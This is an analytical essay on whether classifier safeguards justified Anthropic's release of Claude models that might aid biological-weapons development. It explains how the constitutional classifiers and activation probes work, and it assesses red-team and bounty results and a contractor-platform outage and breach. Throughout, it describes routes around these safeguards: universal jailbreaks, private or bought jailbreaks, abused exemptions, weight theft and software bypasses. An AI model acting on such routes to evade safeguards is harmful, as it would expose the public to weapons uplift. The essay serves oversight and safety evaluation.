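# Do classifier safeguards justify releasing AI models that could help make biological weapons?

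## Anthropic's case for releasing Claude Opus 4

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, contain a good deal of biological knowledge. It is useful to students and vaccine researchers, but it might also help somebody trying to make a biological weapon. Developers train their models to refuse requests for help with such weapons, but users can often get an answer anyway with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. Since 2025 some developers have also protected their strongest models with classifiers, which are separate AI models that screen users' messages and the chatbot's replies and block material they classify as dangerous.

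On 22 May 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops Claude, released Claude Opus 4 although it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make biological weapons. It relied on classifier safeguards to prevent this, and it published its reasons for thinking the release acceptable, in enough detail for outsiders to examine the argument.

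### Why Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary policy on which safeguards it applies as its models grow more capable. Anthropic has revised it repeatedly since September 2023. As of May 2025, the policy grouped these safeguards into levels. Anthropic had released every earlier Claude model under AI Safety Level 2, which roughly meant training the model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting it against opportunistic theft. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, added a stricter deployment standard against misuse by users and a stricter security standard against theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. A thief who copied the weights could run Claude without any classifier.

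Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because of the CBRN-3 threshold. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic never concluded that Opus 4 had crossed it, but explained in its announcement that it had to raise the safeguards unless it had established that a model was far enough below the threshold. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, then in force, allowed the company to deploy a model if its capabilities were clearly short of the threshold, or if the company put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and checked that the model needed nothing stronger.

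Opus 4 was not clearly below the capability threshold for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, on some tasks that stand in for weapons work, and that some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. The journalist Billy Perrigo reported in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that, in internal tests, Opus 4 advised novices on producing biological weapons more effectively than earlier models had. Determining whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold would have taken longer than the launch schedule allowed. Anthropic had already decided after Sonnet 3.7 to have ASL-3 ready for its next top model, partly to start finding faults in the safeguards, and it reserved the right to return to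 the lower level if further testing cleared Opus 4.

That clearance had not come by February 2026, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still expressed significant uncertainty about the danger from Opus 4 and its successors. The company was applying ASL-3 to every model of similar or greater general capability, so safeguards that began as a precaution had become the normal condition of release.

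### The argument, step by step

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) makes the case most fully. It starts from the premise that making a biological weapon takes weeks to months, that much of the work needs skill, and that attempts often fail at one of several bottlenecks. A non-expert would therefore need repeated advice, and Anthropic expected such a person to ask the model dozens of questions over that time. It reached this view after consulting specialists from the consultancy Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, and after a workshop organised by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

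Anthropic therefore argues that the jailbreaks that matter are universal, meaning that a single prompting strategy works on most harmful questions in the subject. A narrow jailbreak works only for a particular question, so an attacker with dozens of questions would have to start again with each one. The jailbreak also has to leave the model's abilities intact, because many tricks that get past a safeguard also make the answers vaguer or wrong. Anthropic calls a jailbreak with both properties "highly effective" and concedes that both are matters of degree.

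Before classifiers, jailbreaks of this sort were public, plentiful and easy to use. Anthropic's central claim is that classifiers change that. Red-teamers it commissioned to attack its own system had found very few universal jailbreaks, and all of them appeared to weaken the model's answers somewhat.

The remaining safeguards are meant to limit how long a jailbreak keeps working after someone finds it. Anthropic pays outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, initially between $1,500 and $26,000 each. It hires firms to watch public forums and black markets, and it planned to run slower, more powerful classifiers over past traffic to spot jailbreaks in use. It can also retrain the blocking classifiers on a newly discovered attack. Anthropic expected this would often take one to ten days, though an attack that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months to fix.

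Anthropic's case depends almost entirely on its assumptions about how much help an attacker needs. If novices need help over a long period, it makes sense to concentrate on universal jailbreaks and to count a repair within days as a success. If they need only a little help, a narrow jailbreak might be enough, and a repair after a week might come too late.

Anthropic also went through other ways in which an attacker might get long-running help, and judged each of them unlikely:

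- The attacker finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it private. Anthropic's answer was that the attacker would have to find it well before the bounty hunters and everyone else did.
- The attacker buys one. The seller would have to keep it from anybody who might report it for the bounty, and the buyer would run an extra risk of detection.
- The attacker abuses an exemption. Some vetted customers use Claude without the blocking classifiers, and an attacker might pose as one or steal a customer's access key. Anthropic relied on vetting and on continued monitoring of these accounts.
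- The attacker steals the weights, or uses a copy that another thief has spread. Here the argument leans on the ASL-3 security standard.
- The attacker asks only innocent-looking questions and assembles the answers. Anthropic replied that it had designed the classifiers with this in mind.

Anthropic's answer on private jailbreaks looks like its weakest. Bounty hunters shorten the life of a private jailbreak only if they find the same one, or one similar enough that the same fix blocks both. Anthropic seems to have moved some way towards this view. In 2025 it wrote of the private-jailbreak route, "We think this is unlikely." In February 2026 it called the route plausible, and relied instead on testers having found only a small number of universal jailbreaks, many of which exploited overlapping weaknesses.

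Anthropic admitted that its protection was weaker against attackers who needed only brief guidance and against approaches to weapons other than those it had studied. The measures were not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up. The threshold covers four classes of weapon, but the first deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons, according to a footnote in Anthropic's account of the ASL-3 measures.

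### One day in five to ten

In Anthropic's main scenario, an attacker uses a highly effective universal jailbreak that anybody could find by searching the internet. Anthropic expected such jailbreaks to be available for "1 day out of 5–10, or less". It gave reasons for thinking they would be rare, but no calculation, so the figure is best read as an informed guess at an upper limit.

In a 90-day weapons project, an attacker who could get real help from the model on between one day in ten and one day in five would have it for 9 to 18 days. The classifiers would block that help on the other 72 to 81 days.

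How much this hampers the attacker depends on how the days with an available jailbreak are distributed. Suppose a new public jailbreak appears every *T* days and Anthropic fixes it after *L* days, with no overlaps. A jailbreak is then available on *L*/*T* of days. If that share is one in ten, five-day repairs correspond to a new jailbreak every 50 days, and thirty-day repairs to one every 300 days. The forecast therefore depends as much on how quickly Anthropic fixes jailbreaks as on how hard they are to find.

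An attacker may instead need continuous help, because each round of laboratory work raises unforeseeable problems. With one five-day opening in every 50 days, someone whose experiment fails just after a repair waits about six weeks for the next opening. If each round of work ends in the gap between openings, four rounds take around 200 days. This delay is a serious obstacle, and a novice might well give up, but a patient attacker could wait it out.

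If a few days are enough for an attacker, the forecast is almost no reassurance. Fifty questions over nine days is fewer than six a day. The attacker can save the answers and can wait for a jailbreak before starting the project. Even one day in ninety would allow a long session. The only remaining protection would then be that jailbreaks make the model's answers worse, plus whatever the classifiers still catch.

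Anthropic acknowledged that a novice might extract a detailed plan in a short time and then carry it out without further help from the model, and wrote that it had no confident view on how likely this was. It "provisionally excluded" such cases from its main analysis, reasoning that someone with months to spend would gain far more from repeated advice than from one short exchange. That is probably true, but it does not establish that a short exchange is harmless.

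Nine months later, Anthropic checked its forecast. It had learned of no publicly known universal jailbreak since May 2025, so by its own measure the count was zero days, well within the limit. Its hired investigators had found none in private spaces either, though Anthropic noted that they might have failed to get into the right ones. Two of the mechanisms that Anthropic had offered in support of the forecast did worse than planned. Jailbreaks that testers reported privately took longer to repair than the company had hoped, and it gave less priority to after-the-fact monitoring of traffic because the results had not been actionable enough. Slow repairs matter most for private jailbreaks, which the forecast does not cover.

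The forecast also depends on the classifiers running. Anthropic had written that it would treat an outage of its output classifiers as somewhat worse than a period when a universal jailbreak was circulating. It expected outages to be rare, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that affected only contractor traffic.

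### Did the release meet the policy?

Under the deployment standard, Anthropic had to show that its measures "make us robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the dangerous capability. It interpreted this as a qualitative requirement to identify the most likely paths by which AI could help someone get and use a biological weapon, and to place "significant obstacles" on them. It considered and rejected stricter readings that would have required it to guard against unlikely paths as well, or to stop every attack along the likely ones.

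Anthropic's reasons for this reading are respectable. Nobody can reliably quantify the risk of an AI-assisted biological attack, so a numerical target would have been falsely precise. The policy already provided for monitoring and quick repair, which would be pointless if Anthropic had promised that its safeguards would never fail. When it made the commitment, almost anyone could use a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic says the standard was meant to change that. The reading was even demanding in one respect, because it measured added harm against a world with only the tools of 2023, so Anthropic could not excuse Claude by pointing to equally helpful rivals.

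The difficulty lies in the seven detailed criteria beneath the headline standard. For red-teaming, Anthropic had to demonstrate that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to consistently extract information that greatly increased their ability to cause catastrophe. Safeguards could be a significant obstacle and still fail this test. In explaining its bounty payments, Anthropic used 50 hours as an illustrative time for a skilled tester to find a good universal jailbreak. That is a little over a working week in a project that would take months. A novice would presumably need much longer, and might never manage it, but a small group with one capable member would have the time. Whether the release met this criterion depends a good deal on who counts as a realistic attacker.

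An outsider cannot settle that from the published documents. Another criterion called for "a compelling case" that Anthropic had mapped the threats sufficiently, but in the public version Anthropic marks details of the threat models as "internal only". Its reason was that publishing them might encourage attempts at misuse, which is hard to dismiss in this field. However, readers cannot examine the basis for the assumption about weeks of guidance, on which the rest of the argument depends. The company also withheld its evidence on the criterion for models that run on partners' systems, citing confidentiality.

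Critics focused on the fact that Anthropic wrote the standard, interpreted it and judged its own compliance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, published on the day of the release, pointed out that breaking the policy carries no penalty beyond damage to the company's reputation. Its main charge was that Anthropic had promised in 2023 to define the next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3, but that its current policy contained no such definition. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic later added that the current policy did set capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete answered that the original promise had also covered tests to give early warning of those capabilities, and that these were missing. The spokesperson also disputed the suggestion that the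 company could rewrite its commitments whenever it liked, saying that changes go through a defined process and need the board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold itself accountable.

One change did go through that process. On 14 May 2025, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed the security standard. The old text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves Anthropic had to guard against. The new text excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic (2026), in its public history of the policy, describes this as a minor revision to a footnote.

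The wording leaves room to doubt that the change was "minor". Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as anyone who has standing access, or can request temporary access, to systems that process model weights. It did not publish how many employees meet that definition. The standard still covered criminal hackers, but the first route of attack Anthropic listed was compromising employees' devices, so the distinction between a hacker and an insider may be small in practice. The company did have countermeasures, including a rule that a second person must approve each request for access to the weights. The timing invites the suspicion that Anthropic weakened the standard because it could not meet the old wording, though nothing it has published confirms or refutes this.

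The change probably matters less for the biological argument than for the policy's credibility. A novice who wants to make a weapon is unlikely to infiltrate an AI company. The more plausible danger is that someone steals the model for money or advantage and copies spread.

### What replaced the test

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, and the ASL-3 standard was no longer the test for release. Anthropic (2026) gave biology as its example of what had gone wrong. The company had expected that when a model reached a threshold, the danger would be clear enough for it to call on governments and competitors to act. Instead its models entered what it called a "zone of ambiguity". They passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. It judged that ASL-3 itself had proved feasible at reasonable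 cost, but worried that a single company might be unable to meet the higher levels.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, recounts that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The third version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, with classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. The broader test is now a recommendation that all developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic expects to meet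 this test continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers adapt.

The new test improves on the old one in one way, because it concerns the likelihood of harm rather than the robustness of a safeguard. But it is not binding, and the remaining firm commitment sets the classifiers of 2025 as the minimum, however capable later models become.

The argument now appears in Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. In the first report, Anthropic judged its own argument strong enough and described its models' contribution to this kind of risk as "very low but not negligible". In August 2026 it rated the risk low, according to a news item carried by Webull.

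The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. Outside review is developing slowly. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the February report's section on automated research and development but not its section on biological weapons. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an external review since April 2026 but did not request one for the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted this in *Anthropic Risk Report* and urged the Trust to request one next time. The policy requires external review only when a report is significantly redacted and also covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research, so heavy redaction of the biological-weapons section alone does not make a review compulsory.

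## How the classifiers work, whom they wrongly block and where they were off

Anthropic calls its safeguards constitutional classifiers because it trains them from a "constitution", a written set of rules on what users may and may not get from the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the first version a few months before Anthropic released Opus 4.

### From written rules to a blocked answer

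The rules are two lists written in ordinary language. In the paper's chemical weapons example, the forbidden list includes acquiring restricted chemicals and the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry. The permitted list is meant to stop the classifier from blocking everything related to the subject. If Anthropic starts to worry about a new danger, it can edit the rules and retrain the classifier.

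A classifier learns from examples, and Anthropic generates most of them artificially. A helpful-only model (a version without safeguards) writes requests covering both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model filters out cases where the helpful-only model refused by accident. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing the existing ones, applying known jailbreaks to them, and prompting a model to invent new attacks. To reduce false positives (harmless requests or answers that the classifier blocks), it also adds a large amount of harmless material collected from contractors.

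The 2025 system used two classifiers trained in this way. The input classifier checked the user's message, and the output classifier checked the reply as the chatbot wrote it. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a set threshold, the system stopped the reply.

To train the output classifier, Anthropic labels each complete example answer as harmful (*y* = 1) or harmless (*y* = 0), and the classifier has to predict that label from every possible beginning of the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, *t*₁ to *t*ₜ, training minimises

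*L* = λ · *L*(next token) + Σ BCE(*y*, *p*(*y* = 1 | first *k* tokens)), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*.

BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a standard penalty that grows steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. Because the sum includes every beginning of an answer, the classifier does better if it recognises a harmful answer early. This matters because the system cannot take back text the user has already seen. The other term maintains the classifier's general ability to predict text, and λ sets that term's weight.

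In automated tests that included unfamiliar jailbreaks, the classifiers cut the share of successful attacks from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. But the system also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power.

These figures describe a classifier for chemical weapons, not the one that produced the most impressive results in human testing. That prototype withstood thousands of hours of attack, but it refused far more requests than later versions. Anthropic deployed different classifiers with Opus 4. They were smaller than the ones it had opened to a public challenge and tuned to produce fewer false positives, and Anthropic warned that they might be less robust as a result.

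### The 2026 redesign

The 2025 design used one classifier to check the message and another to check the answer, so an attacker could try to make each look harmless on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer, as the chatbot writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Testers found serious vulnerabilities less than half as often per attempt as with the old design, but they found only two in the new one, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

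The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to check every answer. The researchers reduced this by adding a first classifier that needs less compute, screens all traffic and passes on roughly a tenth for a closer look. This first classifier can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to another check rather than a refusal.

The first classifier, which screened every exchange, used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second, which rechecked a tenth of them. If the second uses 1 unit per exchange it checks, screening everything takes 0.33 units per exchange and rechecking adds an average of 0.10, for a total of 0.43. The first screen therefore accounted for about 77% of the compute, which made it the obvious place to look for further savings.

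The researchers found those savings inside the chatbot itself. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which it normally uses once and discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

*p* = σ(*W* · ψ + *b*)

Here ψ stands for the activations, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and the function σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. The chatbot already computes the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. During training the researchers average its scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token does not cause a whole answer to be marked as harmful.

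In the final system, a probe screens everything, and a probe and a separate classifier together decide the suspicious cases. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to catch different things. Anthropic also argues that an attacker will find it harder to manipulate a model's activations than its visible output.

Cunningham and colleagues report costs as ratios between systems. Setting the 2025 design at 100 gives approximately the following:

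| Design | What it checks | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers (2025) | Message and answer separately | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | Answer together with the conversation | 150 |
| Exchange classifiers in two stages | The same, after a cheaper first screen | 28 |
| Final system with probes | The same, after a nearly free first screen | Under 4 |

On Opus 4 traffic, the final system added about 1% to computing costs, so cost is no longer much of an argument against classifiers, at least for a company that can read its own model's activations. Anthropic also tried the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a "shadow" deployment, which normally means that a system records what it would block without blocking it. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with the earlier 0.38%.

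OpenAI built a two-stage system for ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, and GPT-5, released the following month. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation touches on biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model assesses whether the content is dangerous. OpenAI also acts against the accounts of users who appear to be seeking dangerous content, so someone who keeps testing the safeguards risks losing access. OpenAI's reasoning resembled Anthropic's. The company had no definite evidence that either model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution and judged them sufficient for release.

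Sorting by topic first helps because it is easier to tell whether a conversation is about biology than whether it is dangerous. But it leaves the second model with the hard task of distinguishing a vaccine researcher from someone pretending to be one.

### Where the false positives fall

A refusal rate averaged over all traffic is a poor measure of how often biologists are refused, because most people who use a chatbot want help with emails, code or homework, which should not trigger a biological classifier.

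In May 2025, Anthropic published an experiment on how quickly it could retrain a classifier against new jailbreaks. Retraining reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%. It also raised the share of biology questions wrongly blocked in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 17.9% to 21.5%. A researcher who asked ten such questions could expect about two to be blocked. Anthropic thought that training on more examples of harmless advanced biology would probably reduce these errors.

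A low average can easily mask high rates like these. Suppose one conversation in a thousand involves graduate-level biology, and a classifier blocks 17.9% of those and nothing else. It would block 179 conversations per million, well under the 500 that the redesigned system flagged, even though specialists would lose more than one conversation in six.

The number of false positives also depends on what the developer considers harmless. In tests before the Opus 4 release, the classifiers blocked either the question or the model's answer for 72.3% of the questions in the Virology Capabilities Test. The test excludes some clearly hazardous information. Anthropic nevertheless presented the result as evidence of good coverage, which it was from the company's point of view, because knowledge that helps a virologist solve laboratory problems could also help an attacker. A virologist with an ordinary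 problem might well call the same block a false positive.

Anthropic blocked a much wider range of queries for Claude Fable 5, a far stronger model that it released in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing this would frustrate legitimate users. Its tests had indicated that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they could not find elsewhere. The alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The choice benefited people who used the model for other work, but people with questions about biology, including patients trying to understand their lab results, got a weaker model.

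When the classifiers block a request to Fable 5, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, in what Anthropic calls a fallback. This is better for the user than a refusal, but it relies on another set of safeguards, because Anthropic treats Opus 5 as capable of helping with the synthesis of known weapons. Opus 5 has the same ASL-3 protections as an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

On 7 August 2026, Anthropic loosened the Fable 5 classifier. It rewrote the constitution to describe benign uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Most of the improvement was in everyday health questions, education and clinical work.

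The change was smaller for professional biologists than that number suggests. Fable 5 still passed requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic conceded that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. Anthropic does not count these blocks as errors, because it regards the requests as dual-use, meaning that the answers could help or harm people. One of its examples is live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen they want to protect people against. Better training can remove blocks on plainly harmless questions, but it can do little about requests that would look the same whether the user meant well or meant harm.

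Anthropic addresses that problem by vetting users. In 2025 its staff reviewed applications for exemptions by hand, checking each organisation's legitimacy, compliance with Anthropic's policies and information security. In 2026 it set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved professionals more permissive biology safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and keeps Fable 5's biological safeguards, while Mythos relaxes them for users who pass this vetting.

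This seems a sensible way to divide the traffic, though it probably suits a pharmaceutical company better than a student or an independent scientist with no institution to vouch for them. It also makes safety depend partly on the vetting, and wrongly approving one person can expose far more information than wrongly allowing one question.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 Risk Report that its biological classifiers had not run on its human-feedback platforms, where contractors converse with Claude and rate its answers. According to The Next Web, the gap lasted from May 2025, when the company first deployed models with these safeguards, until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the platforms and generated about 133 million exchanges.

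The cause was a software flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so no traffic with this flag reached a review system. Anthropic's case for releasing Opus 4 had relied on monitoring to catch some of what the blocking classifiers missed, but monitoring could not cover this traffic.

Anthropic also could not be sure who the contractors were. Outside vendors had vetted them, and many vendors lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated attackers Anthropic worries about. The great majority of contractors could hold open-ended conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, for instance in red-teaming.

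Anthropic then searched for signs of misuse by having Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from red-teaming exercises, and 62 came from neither. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of conversations that might be dual-use. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

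The review is reassuring about the 62 transcripts but less so about the red-teaming ones. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so red-teaming would have been the best cover for an attacker, and Anthropic itself named it as a route an attacker could use. If staff drew their 30 from the 378 flagged red-teaming transcripts, they read about 8% of them. Even if 34 of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have had about a one-in-twenty chance of missing them all. Nothing suggests that there was any real misuse, and real attackers are rare. But the sample was too small to rule it out, and an automated search can overlook questions that seem innocent.

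The fact that the conversations were short is weaker evidence than it seems, because a contractor with months of access could have held many of them. That would be close to the pattern of repeated advice that Anthropic considered most dangerous.

Anthropic ranked a classifier outage as worse than a circulating universal jailbreak, so the gap was serious by its own standard. It had forecast that public jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten, but for these contractors the classifiers were off every day for eleven months. The comparison is not exact, because the forecast concerned jailbreaks that anyone could find online, while this access required a job. It was more like exempting 50,000 people without the vetting that Anthropic required of exempt customers.

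The same platforms also had a security breach. In April 2026, after an outside tip, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, then one of the company's most capable, which was running without blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic contained the model within 90 minutes of learning about the problem and reported that nobody had taken model weights or customer data. Mowshowitz thought biological misuse was unlikely in this case and worried more that someone had used the access to copy the model's abilities into another model.

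In August, Anthropic corrected its February rating from "very low but not negligible" to "low" because of the contractor gap. The gap was open when Anthropic made the February assessment, which had not considered the human-feedback platforms. The change is hard to interpret because, as Mowshowitz points out, neither term seems to have a strict definition.

Anthropic also said that the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed that it did not know about. Mowshowitz considered this the right thing to worry about. He wrote that if he heard someone had defeated the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that they had bypassed them rather than found a jailbreak. In an early example, from Sharma and colleagues' tests of the first prototype, the classifier flagged a harmful answer, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens, which made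 it seem that the tester had found a universal jailbreak.

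## Attempts to break the classifiers

### The first two tests

Anthropic first had people try to break its constitutional classifiers in 2024. It worked with HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, to offer up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of the safeguards, which it had not yet deployed. Anthropic invited 405 people, and 183 of them took an active part, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They attacked a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by prototype classifiers, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours on it over two months.

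No participant succeeded, which required getting detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. Anthropic also reported that no jailbreak got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's for most of the questions. The result therefore doesn't seem to depend on the strict rule, which could have hidden a jailbreak that worked on eight or nine questions.

In February 2025 Anthropic let anyone attack another version online for a week. Entrants tried to get it to answer eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Nearly 14,000 people took part, and 339 got past the first question. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four entrants did in the last two.

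Anthropic counted only one of the four successes as universal. It judged another borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and substantially adapt the method for some other questions. The other two participants used several individual jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

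Anthropic estimates that the winners each needed at least 33 hours and averaged 50. The 339 people who passed the first question spent about 3,700 hours in total, an average of 11 each. Most of them therefore stopped well short of 33 hours, so the fact that only four finished is weak evidence about what a persistent attacker could do. The five days without a winner are also less impressive, because fitting 50 hours into five days means working ten hours a day.

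Two features of the challenge made it easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer contained enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. On the sixth question, the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could investigate suspicious users and fix weaknesses.

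Anthropic compared the jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model, giving points for details that the helpful-only model often included. Averaged over the eight questions, successful jailbreaks scored 4.8 points and the helpful-only model 7.0, so the attackers got roughly 70% as much detail. But the average pass mark was 4.4, and Anthropic acknowledged that participants moved on once they had passed, so the gap may reflect where Anthropic set the pass mark as much as any harm the jailbreaks did to the model's performance. On one question, the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher than the helpful-only ones.

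Neither test used the smaller classifiers that Anthropic deployed with Opus 4. The closest thing to a direct comparison was an automated test in which Anthropic replayed successful attacks from its earlier bounty testing. The version it was preparing for release blocked 98.3% of them, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming. This result is encouraging, but the test included only attacks that Anthropic already knew about.

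### What the bug bounties found

Shortly before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic started another bounty, announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. This bounty and other red-teaming revealed several ways to extract information relevant to biological weapons. In most cases the answers were much worse than an unguarded model's, though Anthropic noted that the gap varied. It said it had found an effective fix for each weakness.

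The programme continued after the release. By February 2026 the top reward had risen from $26,000 to $45,000, and more than 100 hackers were active in an average month. They try to get informative answers to eight biological questions, and Anthropic pays smaller sums for jailbreaks that work on only some of them. Before significantly changing the classifiers, Anthropic generally runs a separate bounty on the new version.

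Outsiders have learned little from this work. Participants sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic gave no count of the jailbreaks they had found in its February 2026 risk report. It described the number of universal jailbreaks as limited and said it had fixed all but the most recent. It also said that most appeared to make the model's answers worse, based on "limited testing".

Anthropic found that no universal jailbreak had become publicly known since May 2025, but universal jailbreaks did exist during those months, and people outside the company knew how to use them. Outsiders can't work out the share of days on which at least one of them worked without knowing how many there were and when they were fixed. The people who found them chose to report them for money, which someone planning an attack would not do.

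### Outside testers

*Claude 4 You*, a LessWrong commentary on the release of Opus 4, reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found a simple universal jailbreak in a six-hour test. It also reports that a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny got past the model's safeguards on the first day, at least for basic material. The first deployed classifiers covered only biological weapons, so anyone who got chemical-weapons information out of Opus 4 had not necessarily beaten them.

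In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* (2025), FAR.AI reported finding what it called critical weaknesses in Opus 4. It said they covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, without separating out biology. FAR.AI worked with Anthropic to reduce the danger. It also bypassed all the real-time safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5, and OpenAI dealt with that weakness before releasing the model.

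Six hours is far less than the 50 that the challenge winners needed. The comparison should lower confidence in 50 hours as an estimate of the time needed to break the deployed system, even though the two figures come from different classifiers and different questions, and FAR.AI's staff break safeguards professionally. FAR.AI's result doesn't contradict Anthropic's claim about public jailbreaks, because FAR.AI announced its jailbreak without publishing it.

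In February 2026 the Seoul security company AIM Intelligence announced that it had bypassed Claude Opus 4.6 in 30 minutes and obtained detailed instructions for both a chemical and a biological weapon (CIO Influence, *Leading AI Model Claude Opus 4.6 Bypassed in 30 Minutes*). This is the company's claim about its own test, and detailed instructions for a biological weapon may still contain errors that only a specialist would notice.

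Government testers have had closer access. In *Our 2025 year in review*, Beaumont (2025), the director of the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that the institute's biosecurity red-teaming with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered dozens of vulnerabilities, including new routes to universal jailbreaks. By December 2025, the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it tested.

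The AI Security Institute also found that universal jailbreaks were getting harder to find. Its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two unnamed leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the later one. That is more reassuring if the earlier system was already hard to break. If the earlier system took 15 minutes, the later one took ten hours, but if the earlier one took two hours, the later one took two working weeks. The institute added that progress varied greatly between developers and subjects. It also cautioned that getting an answer from a model might not indicate the risk, since the answer could be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

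In February 2026, the institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* reported that a fully automated attack had also produced universal jailbreaks of constitutional classifiers, though the attack set off many flags in the process.

Sceptics argue that a new defence looks strong mainly because attackers have not yet adapted to it. Supporters reply that a safeguard is still worth having if it delays attackers and gives the developer a chance to catch them. Anthropic conceded the sceptics' point in 2025, when it wrote that jailbreakers would probably adapt, that defenders would too, and that the balance remained to be seen. The supporters' reply is reasonable, but it depends on somebody monitoring what the classifiers flag. By February 2026 Anthropic was giving less priority to after-the-fact monitoring, but with Claude Fable 5 it later required 30-day retention of customer data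 so that it could study jailbreaks and respond to them.

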